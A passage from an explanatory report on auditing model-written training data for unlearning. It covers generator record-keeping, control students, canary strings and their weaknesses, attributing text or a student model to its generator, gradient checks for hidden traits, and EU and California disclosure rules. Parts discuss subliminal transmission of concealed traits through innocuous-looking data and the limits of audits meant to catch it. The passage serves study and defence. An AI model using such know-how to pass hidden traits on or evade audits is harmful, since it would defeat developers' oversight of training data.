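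Experiments show that these details affect the data. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from the version trained to follow instructions. It classified 96.8% of their texts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also tell the 7-billion-parameter instruction model from the 14-billion-parameter one 77.0% of the time. A record that lists the model only as "Qwen2.5" therefore omits details that affect the text. Sampling settings, which control how a model picks each word from its probabilities, left much weaker traces. Sun and colleagues could tell two sampling methods apart at most 59.6% of the time.

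Records of what a filter discarded can reveal problems with the model that wrote the data. Dang and colleagues' filter discarded many of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers'. A developer who stored only the surviving plans would have lost the clearest sign that something was wrong with the deletion teacher.

Published records are often poor, and some of the studies described earlier leave the generator unnamed or name it inconsistently.

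### Shared base models and separate families

Developers should also record whether the generator and the target share a base model, because experiments show that traits pass much more easily between models that do. However, a developer using a commercial generator may not know its base. Model names are not a reliable guide either, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably share a base despite their different names.

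A related recommendation is to use different model families to write the forget set, write the test and grade the answers. As described earlier, mixing families reduces bias in writing and grading tests, but nobody appears to have tested using different families for all three tasks when removing a capability.

Models from different companies can become similar in style when they are trained on the same model-written text. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two models' texts apart 96.5% of the time before this training, but only 59.8% of the time afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. Using one model as the writer and another as the grader may therefore provide less independence than expected if both learned from the same generator. The experiment measured only style, so it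 doesn't show whether the two models also acquired the same gaps in knowledge.

### Control students

A control student shows how much of a change comes from the teacher's trait and how much from the training itself. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then had it write only numbers. Students trained on more of these numbers did better on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems. The experiment needed controls because any practice with numbers might have helped with arithmetic. Control students trained on shuffled numbers, or on data that shared only the format, improved less.

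This practice has the most experimental support of those described here, because most experiments on subliminal learning depend on it. It is harder to use in production. Researchers give a teacher model its trait deliberately, so they also have the same model without the trait. A developer worried about an ordinary generator has no such copy and can only compare the generator with another writer, whose own habits affect the result.

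The comparison also shows only the traits the developer thinks to measure, and it requires a second training run. Dong and colleagues recommend running the comparison at the scale of the real data, because a small pilot can miss a trait that the full dataset passes on.

### Human-written tests and canary strings

A forget set and a test can share the same gaps, so it helps to have a human-written test that is kept out of the training data. WMDP gave direct evidence that such a test can reveal a generator's influence when it exposed differences between the generators of Zhu and colleagues' biosecurity textbooks.

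A test loses its value once models have trained on its questions. A *canary string* is a unique run of characters that the makers of a test put in its files. A developer can search its training data for the string and drop every document that contains it. If a model reproduces the string, it has probably trained on the test's files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with a canary string in every task.

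*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the method works only if developers know about the string and act on it, and that it can't stop a developer who wants to train on the test.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, has one of the more detailed schemes. Its canary has 28 characters and appears both in the public files and on every item of a private set of questions. A program first looks for an exact copy in a model's output. It then slides a 28-character window along the text and calculates

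$$1 - \frac{\text{lev}(w,t)}{\max(|w|,|t|)}$$

where $w$ is the text in the window, $t$ is the canary, and $\text{lev}$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. This catches a copy with a typing error or a missing character.

The scheme has two weaknesses. The first 22 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that guessed this format but got the last six characters wrong would still score 22/28, or 0.79, so only a higher score is good evidence of memorisation. The private questions also carry the same string as the public files, so a model that reproduces it could have learned it from either. It is hard to establish that the developer of a model trained on the web never collected the public files. A separate string for the private set would avoid this problem.

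Canary strings would also suit forget sets, red-team prompts and audit transcripts, since a later model could learn from them what the developer was trying to remove. But a canary marks only the file it is in, so if a model reads a test and then writes similar questions in its own words, the new text has no marker. Some developers also search their training data for any run of 13 words that appears in a test. This search needs no canary, but it also misses paraphrases. Marking files takes little effort, but there is little evidence to support recommending it, since none of these works measures how much contamination canary strings prevent.

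### Identifying a generator from its text

When nobody kept records, the text itself may show which model wrote it. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). They trained a classifier to identify the model using 10,000 responses from each, and tested it on the rest, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then trained a new classifier on each of several altered versions of the text.

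| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translations by another model | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries by another model | 58.1% |

Much of the signal comes from word choice. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to the text". But the classifier still did well after the text was paraphrased or translated, which removes most such phrases, so the models must also differ in the content of what they write.

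The method should work on model-written textbooks. In a test with four open-weight models, a classifier trained on ordinary conversations correctly identified which model wrote 98.9% of responses to Cosmopedia, a set of prompts for generating synthetic training data. A forget set may contain thousands of texts by one generator, so an auditor could combine many uncertain guesses into a fairly reliable one. This would help to tell apart models from the same family, where accuracy on single texts is much lower. The accuracy for four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, against 25% for random guessing.

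The classifier's main limitation is that it can only choose among models it has seen. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. An auditor whose list of candidate models lacks the true generator can therefore get a clear but wrong answer. The high scores on paraphrased text also came from classifiers trained on similar paraphrases, and an auditor may not know that anyone rewrote the data. Identifying the generator also doesn't show what prompt it had, and the owl experiments depended on the prompt.

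### Tracing the teacher of a finished model

An outside auditor usually has only the finished model, not its training data. But a model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's style. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

Identifying a student model's teacher is harder than telling two students apart. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that comparing how similar a student's text was to each possible teacher's was unreliable. Grammatical patterns, such as recurring sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives, worked better. With five possible teachers, their accuracy was well above the 20% expected from guessing, but there were still many errors.

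*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a more realistic version of the problem. The auditor sees only the released model's answers, the true teacher may not be among the candidates, and the student may have had several more rounds of training since it learned from that teacher. If the method finds no match, the evidence doesn't point to any candidate, but it doesn't rule any of them out either.

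These methods look for signs of imitation, so they probably wouldn't reveal a generator that wrote only a forget set, because the target doesn't learn to imitate that set. A generator that wrote only the final test doesn't affect the target's weights, so examining the target couldn't identify it.

### Looking for a trait in the gradients

A developer who has the training data and the target's weights can also check for a hidden trait before training. Hadley and Gultepe tried this on number lists from teachers that preferred particular animals. They ran the lists through the original model and calculated the average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at one layer:

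$$\bar{g} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L}(x)\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at position $t$ in list $x$. The gradient shows which shift in the activations would make the numbers easier to predict. If a steering vector for cats produced the numbers, that shift should line up with the vector.

In Gemma 2B, the gradients for each animal's numbers correlated clearly with that animal's steering vector, and adding the gradient direction to the model's activations moderately changed its preferences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was weaker, and adding the direction had no coherent effect. The activations alone revealed nothing about the animal in either model.

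The method is far from a usable audit. It failed completely when the teacher's preference came from a system prompt, and developers normally control a generator with prompts. Hadley and Gultepe also had the correct steering vectors in advance, and say they probably would not have recognised the signal without them. Weckbecker and colleagues' gradient filter has the same limitation.

### The European template

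The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by its AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

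Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data that a provider, or someone acting for it, created to train a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model", for example through distillation or feedback from AI judges. The provider must name each general-purpose model that generated the data, if that model is on the market. It must also give some information about any other generators, including its own unreleased models. A separate section requires the provider to name any released model that it modified, so a reader could sometimes work out that the generator and the model trained on its data share a base model.

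The template doesn't require the prompts, the filters, how much each generator wrote or the data's purpose. It also excludes the use of models to clean or enrich existing data.

The notice doesn't mention unlearning, but the summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. The natural reading is that this includes forget sets, because unlearning uses them to change the model's weights. A provider that used GPT-4o-mini to write a forget set would then have to name GPT-4o-mini, but could list it alongside every other generator without saying what it wrote.

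A provider that downloads a published forget set has to disclose even less. Free public datasets go in another section, where the provider has to name only those that make up more than 3% of the public data of their type, such as text. A forget set of 20,000 sentences is far below that threshold, so the provider only has to describe it in general terms.

Test questions fall outside the template unless the provider also trains on them. The same goes for a judge that only grades the test.

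### California's AB 2013

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites before they release a generative AI system to Californians. The first deadline was 1 January 2026.

The law is broader than the European template in that it defines training to include "testing, validating, or fine tuning" by the developer, according to the full text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024). A developer's own test data therefore counts, though an outside auditor's probably doesn't. The law is much weaker than the template on synthetic data, because the developer has to state only whether it used any. The developer may explain why it did, but doesn't have to name the generator.

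The definition of synthetic data may also leave out some model-written text. It covers artificial data that is made from "seed data" and shares some of its statistical characteristics. GPT-4o-mini wrote its textbooks from little more than the name of a topic, so a developer could argue that there was no seed data. Another item requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of the datasets. A developer could name the generator there, but the law doesn't specify whether a model counts as a source.

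The disclosures published so far tend to be general. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, including synthetic data. An outsider could not have used such a broad category to trace the goblin words.

The law may not survive in its current form. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is challenging it as compelled speech and says even a partial account of its sources could help competitors. California argues that the required summaries are factual information about a product. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents a brief that supports a relaxed standard of review for such laws. A district judge refused to block enforcement in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI found no published decision as of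 28 November, and the disclosure duty remains in effect.

### Generators that disclosure would miss

The table applies both sets of rules to the ways a model can contribute to removing a capability. The entries follow the wording of the two texts, neither of which deals directly with unlearning.

| What the generator did | European template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a retain set for the developer | Name, if the generator is on the market | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
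| Wrote a forget set for the developer | Probably the name, but not the purpose | Whether the developer used synthetic data, if the definition applies |
| Wrote a small public forget set that the developer downloaded | General description of the data | General description of the data and its source |
| Chose keywords for a filter | Probably nothing | Whether the developer processed the data, and why |
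| Wrote the developer's test | Nothing | Whether the developer used synthetic data, if the definition applies |
| Graded the answers to a test | Nothing | Probably nothing |

So neither set of rules would reliably reveal a model used only to write a forget set, and neither requires a developer to name a model used only to write a test. This isn't surprising, because the Commission designed its template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. A provider could still use the template's optional box for comments on synthetic data to state which models wrote the forget set and the test.
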